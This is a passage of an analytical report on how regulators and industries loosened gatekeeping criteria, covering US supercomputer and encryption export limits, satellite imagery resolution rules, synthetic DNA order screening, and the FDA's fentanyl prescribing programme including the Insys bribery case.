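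The rise to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had much weaker support. The Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, which would rate close to that figure, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002). By May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. The others said they would not introduce one that year or had no plans to, citing a lack of software and customers.

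The effort to change the limit began with an August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. One of its two co-chairs was the head of government affairs at Unisys, the only company on the list that was making the server. Industry representatives told Defense officials that the servers would soon flood the market, that China was the long-term market that mattered, and that foreign competitors would take it if the limit did not change. Commerce had the authority to formally study foreign availability but did not because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

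The old limit appears to have cost US exporters little. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, including six for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US military's computing needs. The Defense officials who prepared the justification told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

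The Commerce Department denied that the industry letter was the only prompt, noting that most countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 33-nation forum that coordinates such controls, wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but argued that clusters made the conclusion right anyway. An October 2001 Defense Department study, however, found that clusters did not match the stand-alone machines that US vendors sold. The administration also had not cited clustering to justify the increase when it reported to Congress.

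Every one of these changes was announced, with exact figures and dates in the rules. The administration was largely justified in raising the limits as chips became faster and clusters proved effective, though it never showed what the military consequences would be. The 2002 increase fits the definition of erosion because the evidence available at the time did not support it. Commercial pressure clearly contributed, since industry started the process and provided the main factual claim. The wait did not expose the weakness of that claim before the new limit took effect on 3 March 2002 (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002). GAO published its findings in August.

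In December 2002 the rest of the Wassenaar countries caught up, agreeing to raise the shared control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the matching change in US rules a year later. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 controls. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and deleted the section of its export regulations on fast computers. The reporting duty remained in law, but in 2017 President Trump delegated it to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had been defending the increases in the limit since the 1990s.

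### Encryption and the price of a longer key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number to try. A machine that tests 100 billion keys a second could try all 40-bit keys in 11 seconds, all 56-bit keys in about eight days, and all 128-bit keys in around 10²⁰ years.

In the early 1990s the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition. From 1992 it quickly approved exports of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which were short enough that US intelligence could still read foreign users' messages. Software companies complained that foreign customers would not buy products with deliberately weak security.

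In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. His order allowed controls that promote "the development of a key recovery management infrastructure". Key recovery means that the user or a third party keeps a spare way to unlock the data, which police could obtain with legal authority. An interim Commerce rule of 30 December 1996 made a commitment to key recovery an eligibility criterion for sellers. For the next two years, a company could export products with 56-bit keys if it committed to building key recovery into its products, and it had to renew the permission every six months by showing progress.

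The government offered companies a larger export market for 56-bit encryption products in return for a safeguard, key recovery. In principle, the new protection justified the higher limit, but companies received the benefit first and customers had little reason to want the protection. On 31 December 1998, when the two-year arrangement was about to end, Commerce dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also opened exports of stronger encryption to banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in many countries.

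The retail exemption followed on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, a company could sell a retail product with keys of any length to almost any buyer, including foreign governments, outside the embargoed countries. A product counted as retail, roughly, if the public could buy it freely, users could not easily alter its encryption, and the seller did not customise it. Eligibility now depended mainly on how a company sold the product, and the buyer's identity hardly mattered for retail goods.

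The government announced these changes too, usually months before it issued the rules. Whether they were justified depends on how one weighs the risk of misuse against the risk to ordinary users. Strong encryption was as useful to a terrorist or a foreign army in 2000 as it had been in 1996, so the government could not claim that the risk of misuse had fallen. But the limits increasingly put everyone else at risk. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine about as fast as the one in the example above and used it to break a 56-bit key in less than three days. After that, a 56-bit limit left banks and shoppers exposed to anyone with a modest budget. Researchers had also published strong encryption methods that programmers outside the United States could use.

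On balance the loosening was justified, mainly because it protected legitimate users. Commercial pressure was strong, but members of Congress had also introduced bills to lift the controls, and academics were challenging the controls in court as a restriction on free speech.

### Sharper pictures from space

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that each dot covers. A car takes up about two dots at 2 metres, enough to notice that something is there, and about 50 at 0.4 metres, enough to recognise what it is.

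Under a 1992 act, private companies need a Commerce Department licence to operate imaging satellites. A 1994 presidential directive instructed officials to look favourably on systems whose capabilities were available, or planned to be available, on the world market. Commerce licensed images with a resolution of about 1 metre that year and about half a metre from the end of 2000. For some years, satellites could capture finer detail than their operators were allowed to sell to ordinary customers. GeoEye-1, a US satellite launched in 2008, had a resolution of about 0.41 metres, but its operator had to coarsen images to 0.5 metres for these customers. In June 2014 Commerce let DigitalGlobe sell images at 0.4 metres immediately and at 0.25 metres once a new satellite had been working for six months.

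The limits on satellite images were less public than those on computers because the Commerce Department set conditions in each operator's licence. The public learned of the 2014 change from DigitalGlobe, which had applied for it and had an interest in advertising it. If the department had relaxed a condition that no company wanted to publicise, outsiders might not have known.

Congress made a special rule for Israel in section 1064 of the defence authorisation act for 1997, which allows licences for images of the country only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources. The Commerce Department set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres. Half-metre images later became commercially available from French satellites launched in 2011 and 2012, and archaeologists who wanted to study sites in the region argued that the US limit no longer had a basis. The department kept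 it until July 2020, when it found that foreign companies were readily and consistently offering images of Israel at 0.4 metres, and lowered the limit to match.

Limits on satellite images went the opposite way from limits on computers. The official test was availability in both cases. Commerce had accepted a forecast of availability for the Itanium servers, but with satellite images a sensitive ally cared about the result, and Commerce demanded proof that foreign images were on regular sale.

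In May 2020 Commerce wrote the comparison into its general satellite rules, which took effect that July. The rules sort each system by what its pictures add to the market:

- if unlicensed sources, mostly foreign ones, offer substantially the same images, the system gets the fewest conditions
- if only other US-licensed companies offer them, the government can also order temporary limits on what the operator collects or sells
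- if nobody offers them, the Defense and State Departments can add further conditions, which expire after a year unless the government extends them, up to a total of three years

Commerce had proposed a stricter version in 2019 and rewrote it after companies objected, so commercial pressure shaped the change openly. The loosening is easy to justify for images that foreign companies already sell. It is harder to justify for new capabilities, because those restrictions expire after three years whether or not any rival has caught up, on the assumption that by then the risk will have faded or the government will have adapted.

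### Who decides what counts as equivalent

In all three cases the executive branch judged whether foreign products were equivalent, and it changed the standard of proof to suit the decision. The Commerce Department told GAO in 1998 that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that "worldwide" availability mattered more. Worldwide availability included US-made computers that had already spread abroad. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that US exports were helping to create foreign availability.

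The Stanford study held that a computer became uncontrollable after two years of open sale, partly because the maker would by then have lost track of machines that customers had replaced. By that reasoning, any product eventually qualifies for release, even if no foreign company ever makes one, as long as the exporter sells enough of them in countries where sales are already legal.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration justified exports of faster computers by their availability around the world, but in November it took the opposite position on encryption. The president's order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the evidence was too secret to argue over in public or in court. The order also exempted encryption from the legal provisions on foreign availability.

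GAO noted in 2002 that Commerce had rejected a claim of foreign availability from makers of semiconductor equipment, even though they had proved that foreign competitors were selling to restricted destinations. The computer makers offered less proof for the same kind of claim, yet Commerce raised the limit on computers. Senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for formal assessments, so the department relied for its facts on the companies that wanted the limit raised. Unlike the garages and pollution auditors described earlier, Commerce took no fee from the companies it dealt with.

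Cluster computing is the best example of a well-supported argument for loosening export limits. A national laboratory, which had no computers to sell, confirmed the speed that people had reached with openly sold parts, and a working cluster in India showed that a restricted country could build one. GAO tested the Itanium claim more simply, by phoning or writing to ten companies and asking what they made. Commerce could have done the same before the president sent the report to Congress.

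## Synthetic DNA orders and customer screening, 2009–2026

Companies that make DNA to order have mostly set their own eligibility criteria. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, no country required them to screen orders as of September 2024. A DNA company that checked its customers carefully could lose business to a rival that didn't, whereas US export limits applied to every American computer maker. In 2009 the two largest sellers proposed a cheaper form of screening for the whole industry, but backed down within months.

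### Checking an order and the person who placed it

Buying a gene is simple. As *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology describes, a scientist enters the sequence on a company's website and pays, and the company builds and ships the strand. Scientists use these genes to develop vaccines and study disease. But in 2002, researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that someone could obtain a virus without having a sample of it.

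A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each DNA sequence, and the proteins it could encode, with databases of known genes. The company is looking for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the usual industry procedure, a human expert reviews each flagged order and accepts it, accepts it after a closer look at the customer, or rejects it. Many flags are false alarms because harmless microbes share ordinary "housekeeping" genes with dangerous ones.

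The know-your-customer check also has two levels. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the main industry protocol of 2009. Every customer gave an institution, a shipping address and contact details, and the company checked the customer's name against government lists. If a customer wanted DNA from a regulated pathogen, they also had to state its intended use, and the company independently verified the customer.

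In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, from the US company Blue Heron. The company's reviewers judged that the order was legitimate and probably for vaccine work, and the company filled it. Blue Heron had flagged many pathogen sequences by then and had never identified a malicious customer, but that is only weak evidence that its check worked.

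Expert review is the expensive part of screening, and its relative cost has risen as DNA has become cheaper. In 2002, scientists assembled the first virus from synthetic DNA at a cost of more than $10 per base pair, or "letter", according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). Gene prices have since fallen more than tenfold, but experts still need time to read a flagged order and contact the customer. Epstein and colleagues describe the burden only in relative terms, so the following figures are invented. If a one-hour review costs $100, that is 2% of the price of a $5,000 gene and 40% of the price of a $250 gene. If one order in 50 needs a review, the average cost is $2 an order. Software with fewer false alarms can therefore save a company money without weakening the check.

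### The contest of 2009

Five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology in 2007 and had drafted a code of conduct by mid-2008. Under the code, software would find the closest known match to each order, and an expert would assess anything worrying. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* reported that if the expert confirmed a risk, the seller would fill the order only for a legitimate customer who could show that the research was benevolent. Many suppliers already worked roughly this way.

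In mid-2009 DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, proposed an alternative to expert screening. Software would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep updating. This would be faster and cheaper but would catch only listed sequences, while an expert with access to all known genes might also notice a dangerous one that nobody had listed.

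*Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the automated method was less capable than the screening many companies already did, and by September its supporters had withdrawn it. They then met privately with other large suppliers. On 19 November 2009 DNA2.0 and GeneArt joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Their protocol required expert review of flagged orders, as the German code did.

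By then the argument was mostly about control. GeneArt and Blue Heron had refused to sign the German code because it left technical decisions to an expert group the companies did not control. The German association had drafted its code openly with any firm that wanted to join. The consortium's five members wrote theirs in secret, and smaller firms worried that they would have no say in later changes to it.

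Plans for enforcing a standard relied partly on large buyers, but there is little evidence that these buyers caused the withdrawal. The German association intended to give compliant firms a seal of approval to use in advertising. It expected big pharmaceutical companies to want more proof than a seal, so it planned to certify suppliers every year. *Double-Edged DNA* suggests that major customers and scientific societies could also refuse to buy from companies that did not screen. A *Nature* editorial described the same kind of pressure as "just a hope."

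The cheaper standard more likely failed because it was public. DNA2.0 and GeneArt were asking the rest of the industry to adopt it, so they had to describe it, and competitors could compare it with their own practice. A company that quietly stopped paying experts to review its orders would have avoided that scrutiny.

### Government guidance and the consortium's protocol

The next threat to the stricter standard was draft voluntary guidance that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in November 2009. It used a method called Best Match, in which software would flag an order only if the closest known match to its DNA sequence came from a pathogen or toxin on a government control list. This excluded some dangerous organisms, including the SARS virus, which officials had kept off the list to avoid impeding public health research.

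At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that had argued for fast, cheap screening would adopt Best Match if the government endorsed it. Others would then have to follow to stay competitive, leaving the industry with weaker screening than most firms already practised. HHS kept Best Match in its final guidance that October, saying that the alternatives needed far more expert labour and that nobody could yet write objective criteria for dangerous sequences outside the official lists. Some in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than their own.

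The consortium's written protocol did not sink to the government's level. Its later versions, and the government's own revision, mostly added requirements.

| Date | Document | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Consortium protocol, first version | Expert review of flagged orders, customer checks, eight years of records |
| October 2010 | HHS guidance | Screening of all orders for double-stranded DNA, using Best Match |
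| November 2017 | Consortium protocol, version 2 | A shared pathogen database with yearly updates, more flexible screening methods than Best Match, regulated sequences only for *bona fide* laboratories |
| May 2020 | Consortium protocol, version 2.1 | Recommended screening of mixed pools of short strands |
| October 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Detection of sequences as short as 50 nucleotides instead of 200, harmful sequences from unlisted organisms, duties for resellers and makers of DNA-printing machines |
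| September 2024 | Consortium protocol, version 3 | No DNA from regulated pathogens for resellers that do not identify the end users |

Some of the people who would bear the cost of tighter screening supported it. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening made up a growing share of the price of DNA. Yet they broadly agreed that the government should require screening to detect sequences as short as 40 or 50 base pairs. They asked the government to cut costs in other ways, above all by supplying an annotated database of dangerous sequences.

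Two announced changes loosened the standards. In one, the 2023 guidance asked sellers to keep certain records for three years, or eight if possible, whereas the 2010 version had asked for eight. The consortium kept its eight-year rule.

The other change was to the White House's 2024 framework for federally funded research. The April draft covered every sequence found only in a regulated organism. After comments from stakeholders, the final September version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This exempts harmless genes from dangerous organisms, so it could reduce false alarms at little risk. But it depends on knowing which genes are harmful, and the National Academies had found in 2010 that scientists could not predict this from a sequence alone.

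### Testing whether sellers follow the rules

An outsider can test how carefully a company applies its protocol by ordering, without a proper reason, DNA that the seller ought to question. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, designed with scientists' advice to pose little hazard. This was one order from one company, so it gave no failure rate. The newspaper also reported that many companies screened orders only some of the time or not at all.

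Sellers said at the time that they did not screen strands that short because doing so risked false alarms. Some biosecurity specialists added that a short strand is only the start of a long and difficult process. The story still led to calls for regulation, and that summer seven companies formed an earlier consortium to harmonise their checks and lobby for workable rules. They agreed a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

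The German association considered routinely testing its members with fake orders for pathogen sequences, a check much like the surprise repeat measurements of pollution in Gujarat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a company had to demonstrate its screening to join the larger consortium, but that nobody had to retest it afterwards. A member could therefore have cut back its expert reviews and kept its membership.

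*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that studies have found vulnerabilities in current screening practices and substantial differences between them. Tests of the software alone are more encouraging. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently updated programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Even with excellent software, though, a company can still accept a customer's story without checking it.

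A published list of companies that failed test purchases would show malicious buyers where to order. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also want disclosures vague enough that nobody can easily tell which providers might let a dangerous order through. This vagueness protects the public from the weakest sellers in the short run, but it also prevents customers from noticing when a seller's standards slip. An auditor could keep the details confidential and publish only a list of companies that currently pass.

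### The government as a large buyer

US policy has gradually moved towards such a list, with federal research money as the incentive. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government tie its funding to buying from compliant sellers. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that sellers widely followed the voluntary guidance. It argued that a purchasing rule would give them more incentive to comply, because federal grantees and contractors made up so much of the US market. In 2022 California passed a law requiring its state university system to adopt guidance on buying from sellers with safeguards.

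The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made screening a condition of federal funding. From 26 April 2025, grantees were to buy only from sellers that declared their own compliance. Stricter screening, covering sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, was to follow in October 2026. Agencies had not produced the technical standards and stress tests the government had promised by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework.

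On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, President Trump ordered a revised or new framework within 90 days. The order called for stronger enforcement and a way to cover research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts such research at about 25% of US research on human pathogens. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and until then the government had publicly rejected the old rule without settling on a new one.

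The new policy replaces sellers' own declarations with outside verification. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties of an approved supplier:

- submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

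NIST will also run adversarial tests on both screeners and suppliers. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. HHS will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so buyers will no longer have to rely on a seller's own assurance.

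These duties take full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's work depends on its budget. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays biosecurity researchers' reactions reported by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that the 50-nucleotide floor still left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

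### Sellers that skip the checks

Voluntary screening held up fairly well among the large companies, at least on paper. The consortium grew from five members to 23 by 2022, and it kept a human expert in the screening process after two founders had tried to remove that step. These companies had reputations to protect, and some feared clumsy legislation. They could also be liable for selling certain sequences, because US law restricts some pathogen DNA even though it doesn't require screening.

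*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones remained inconsistent. The consortium's share of the market was about 80% in 2009 and, on a somewhat different measure, still about 80% in 2024. Most legitimate customers may therefore buy from companies that have promised to screen, but a malicious buyer needs only one seller that doesn't. The November 2026 policy states that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. Competition from such firms seems to have limited how far screening spread, though it did not lower the leading companies' written criteria. It is unknown whether it led those companies to apply their criteria less strictly, because the consortium did not retest its members.

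Cheaper screening could shrink the advantage of skipping it. SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, offers free software that aims to fully automate screening with very few false alarms. DNA2.0 and GeneArt had a similar goal in 2009, but dropping the human reviewer would be easier to justify now if tests showed that the software missed no more dangerous orders than experts do.

The companies that screen have also asked for laws that bind their competitors. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require screening across the private sector. Neither it nor its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had become law by mid-November. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter supporting such a law, signed by leaders of US DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI,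 Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Manufacturers have a commercial interest in whether screening is mandatory. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would give compliant companies a competitive advantage and shut noncompliant ones out of the world's largest market. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily and might use the rules to protect their market position. They recommend clear public standards and a larger market in third-party screening, so that small sellers do not have to build their own systems.

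Britain still relies on the voluntary guidance it published in October 2024. It recommends that sellers have customers update their details every 18 months, so that approvals don't rest on outdated information. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit sellers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

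## Fentanyl prescribing limits run by the manufacturers, 2011–2026

Outsiders seldom learn how strictly a gatekeeper applies its criteria, but insurance records show roughly how many patients failed the main test in a US programme for fast-acting fentanyl. Patients qualified for the drugs only if their bodies had already adapted to opioids. The manufacturers ran the programme, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required, and reported on it to the agency. By their own analysis, between a third and a half of patients did not appear to qualify, yet their annual reports listed no cases of doctors breaking the rule.

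### The criterion and the risk behind it

The drugs are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that release fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved these products only for sudden bursts of pain ("breakthrough pain") in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock.

A briefing document from the FDA (2018) gives the programme's definition of opioid tolerance. A patient qualified after taking at least one of the following for a week or longer, or an equally strong dose of another opioid:

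- 60 mg of oral morphine a day
- 30 mg of oral oxycodone a day
- 8 mg of oral hydromorphone a day
- 25 mg of oral oxymorphone a day
- a skin patch releasing 25 micrograms of fentanyl an hour

Opioids slow breathing, and regular use makes the body more resistant to that effect. A few hundred micrograms of fentanyl can stop the breathing of a patient without this resistance. According to the programme's forms, a fatal overdose could happen at any dose, so a doctor could not make the drug safe for such a patient by starting with a low dose.

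The limits followed looser safety plans that had failed. The FDA approved the first of these fentanyl products for home use, Actiq, in 1998 and a second, Fentora, in 2006, each with a plan that relied mainly on education and warnings. In 2007 Fentora's manufacturer, Cephalon, asked to market it for chronic pain in patients without cancer. In May 2008 the FDA's outside advisers heard that patients had died after taking the drug for migraine or back pain, and that prescriptions to patients without opioid tolerance were rising. They voted 17 to 3 against the request and called for a register of doctors and patients. The FDA approved a single programme for all the manufacturers on 28 December 2011, and it began in March 2012.

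### What the programme checked

Doctors and pharmacies had to complete training and enrol, then repeat both every two years. Each patient signed an agreement form with the doctor. Before dispensing, most pharmacists sent the prescription details to the programme's database through the network they already used for insurance claims.

The database could confirm that the doctor had enrolled and that the form was on file. The FDA lists incomplete forms and unenrolled doctors as reasons the database rejected prescriptions, but not a patient's lack of tolerance. In the year to October 2017, the database authorised about 92% of 69,211 prescriptions. A doctor had ten working days to send the form, and the patient could fill up to three prescriptions in the meantime, even though the first dose could kill a patient without tolerance.

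At first the form made the doctor state "My patient is opioid tolerant", followed by the definition. Some doctors and the manufacturers' group complained that this restricted clinical judgement. In November 2013 the FDA changed the sentence to begin "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are those who", followed by the same definition. A doctor who knew that a patient was not tolerant could truthfully sign the new version. The FDA also removed a statement in which patients acknowledged that they had to be taking another opioid regularly before starting fentanyl.

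The FDA later maintained that the new wording had not changed anyone's responsibilities but conceded that its effect on prescribing was unclear. The definition of tolerance stayed the same, so someone comparing only the definitions would have missed the change. The FDA's stated reasons were clinical judgement and patients' access to the drugs. It did not argue that the risk had fallen or that another safeguard had improved, so the change fits the definition of erosion.

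The manufacturers were also responsible for finding violations. Their plan allowed them to warn, suspend or remove a doctor who prescribed to a patient who was not opioid-tolerant, but they looked for such cases mainly in call-centre reports, the programme's own database and voluntary reports. Ordinary pharmacies reported their own violations. In the year to October 2017, the manufacturers learned of nine cases in which these pharmacies had bypassed the database or ignored a rejection. That year, two integrated health systems dispensed more than half of their fast-acting fentanyl without authorisation.

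### What the programme's own documents showed

In September 2012, researchers requested the programme's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA released 3,812 pages in January 2018, and an appeal against its redactions produced another 1,065. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues published their analysis, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2019, using figures that came from the manufacturers. Two co-authors had been senior FDA officials, and a third held a stake in a consultancy whose clients included plaintiffs in opioid lawsuits.

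In 2015 the FDA requested an analysis of prescription claims, which found that 12,916 of the 25,322 patients who received the drugs (51%) had no record of a sufficient opioid dose over the seven days before their fentanyl prescription. The FDA's summary of the same assessment gives the share as up to 42%. In a later breakdown by product, 34.6% to 55.4% of patients were not opioid-tolerant. If the manufacturers' enforcement system had detected one in a hundred of those 12,916 patients, it would have recorded about 129 cases. It recorded none, and no doctor lost the right to prescribe.

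Most doctors seemed to know the rule. In the survey for the same year as the 51% figure, only about 12% of prescribers thought that non-tolerant patients could have the drugs. But 34% said they prescribed them for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, down from 39% two years earlier. That use is legal if the patient is tolerant, but it contradicted the programme's training. These doctors' most common reasons were that the drugs worked well, acted quickly or succeeded where others had failed, so more training would probably not have changed their minds.

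The surveys may also have made the programme look better than it was, because doctors who ignored the rules had little reason to volunteer. The manufacturers paid each prescriber $125 to take part and closed each survey at about 300 responses. Over the five years, fewer than 6% of the prescribers they contacted answered.

The FDA had warning signs long before it changed the programme.

| Date | What the FDA knew | What it did |
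|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Earlier plans had not kept the drugs from non-tolerant patients | Decided that a stricter programme was necessary |
| August 2014 | 14% of surveyed prescribers thought non-tolerant patients could have the drugs | Asked the manufacturers to track doctors who prescribed to such patients |
| August 2015 | The manufacturers' injury reports could not show who was tolerant | Asked for an analysis of claims |
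| November 2016 | About half of patients appeared non-tolerant | Asked for figures by product |
| December 2017 | At least a third appeared non-tolerant on every product | Concluded that the programme was missing its overall goal, and asked the manufacturers to validate their method |
| March 2019 | Advisers had recommended changes and *JAMA* had published the study | Announced that doctors would have to document tolerance |

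The FDA asked for better data at almost every step, and its comments usually arrived eight to ten months after each report. It had never set a maximum share of ineligible patients above which it had to act. The only numerical standard Rollman and colleagues found was for the surveys, where 65% correct answers counted as adequate understanding.

### Whether the threshold had fallen

Claims data can make tolerant patients look non-tolerant, because they omit opioids that a patient paid for in cash or received in hospital. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* examined 153,385 episodes of treatment with opioids meant only for tolerant patients, and more than half showed no evidence of tolerance in claims or health records. Either doctors very often ignore such labels, or the records often miss tolerance, or both. But the fentanyl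 figure would come near the zero that the manufacturers reported only if most of the patients who looked non-tolerant were in fact tolerant.

Actual practice was far from the written criterion, but the gap narrowed between the programme's launch and 2014. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) compared prescriptions before and after the launch, using those paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. One co-author worked at the FDA. Before the launch, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by more than a fifth when the programme began, then fell by about 2% a month until the data ended in 2014.

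Fleischman and colleagues' 30% is not directly comparable with the manufacturers' 51%. Fleischman's team counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any one of five periods, from the last 7 days to the last 90, while the manufacturers looked only at the days immediately before the prescription. But the Medicare study used the same method throughout, so its downward trend is good evidence that the programme raised the threshold applied to these patients.

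The threshold used in practice was far below the written criterion from the start, and the programme closed only part of the gap, so this was not the organisational drift that Vaughan and Snook described. The 2013 change to the form did loosen the rules on paper, but the Medicare figures show no increase in prescribing to non-tolerant patients afterwards.

### Bribes at Insys and weak checks everywhere

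Insys Therapeutics won approval for a fentanyl spray called Subsys in January 2012 and joined the programme the same day. Its sales campaign for the spray is the clearest evidence of commercial pressure. According to *Founder and Former Chairman of the Board of Insys Therapeutics Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, the company's founder, John Kapoor, approved a "speaker programme" that supposedly paid doctors to educate other doctors over lunches and dinners, but in practice paid them for writing more and stronger prescriptions.

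Kapoor insisted that the money spent on doctors bring in twice as much profit, and in October 2012 he had the head of marketing calculate the return on each speaker. The company dropped doctors who prescribed too little. Kapoor also approved bribes to doctors he knew were prescribing opioids abusively.

Insurers were a separate obstacle because they wanted to know the diagnosis before paying. Insys employees called them, posing as the doctor's staff, and followed a misleading script, for instance to suggest that a patient had cancer pain. A federal jury convicted Kapoor and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy in May 2019. Prosecutors asked for 15 years in prison for Kapoor, and the judge sentenced him to 66 months. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Massachusetts has since collected the full $48.3 million that the court ordered the executives to repay patients, insurers and Medicare.

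The campaign seems to have increased total sales. Fleischman and colleagues found that Medicare prescriptions for these drugs fell by about 27% when the programme began, then climbed back to nearly their old level from mid-2013 as Subsys sales grew. The number of doctors prescribing them stayed low, so each wrote more prescriptions on average. One would expect this from a company that paid its top prescribers, although the study can't prove that the bribes caused it.

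The data suggest that tolerance checks were weak across the whole class of drugs, not just for Insys's product, Subsys. Before Subsys was on sale, about 30% of first prescriptions in the Medicare data went to patients without known opioid tolerance. In the manufacturers' later analysis, the non-tolerant share was at least 34.6% for every product. Commercial pressure made this weakness more dangerous because the checks accepted doctors' signatures, and a company was willing to bribe doctors.

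The manufacturers also had little reason to look hard for violations, since removing a doctor meant losing that doctor's prescriptions. Insys belonged to the group responsible for finding improper prescribing while it was paying doctors to prescribe. Insurers, by contrast, saved money when they refused claims, and they asked for a diagnosis, so Insys needed a team of impostors to get claims approved.

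### Replies and a stricter check

The FDA's main defence was that its evidence was poor. After the *JAMA* study appeared, The Day's *FDA, drug companies, doctors mishandled use of fentanyl painkiller, report says* quoted an official who cited "gaps in data" on how doctors used the drugs and what harm resulted. The data did have gaps, but the FDA had approved a programme that relied on the manufacturers for most of it. The law also requires the FDA to limit the burden such programmes place on patients and the health system, and its reviewers worried that falling enrolment might leave some cancer patients with no certified doctor nearby.

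The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, reviewed the programme in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). FDA staff told the office that the manufacturers had made a good-faith effort and that a programme can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer. As of September 2019, the FDA had found no violations by manufacturers. The office recommended that the FDA seek simpler powers to fine companies, because its existing penalties were impractical for minor breaches and could cut patients off from drugs they needed.

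The manufacturers also emphasised access, arguing that the programme had to avoid leaving cancer pain untreated. At the advisory meeting in August 2018, they offered to put a statement of tolerance back on the patient form, flag non-compliant doctors earlier, check their claims method against medical records and set up a patient registry, according to RAPS's *FDA Advisory Committee Considers Tweaking Opioid*. Restoring the statement would have largely reversed the 2013 change, which their own group had lobbied for.

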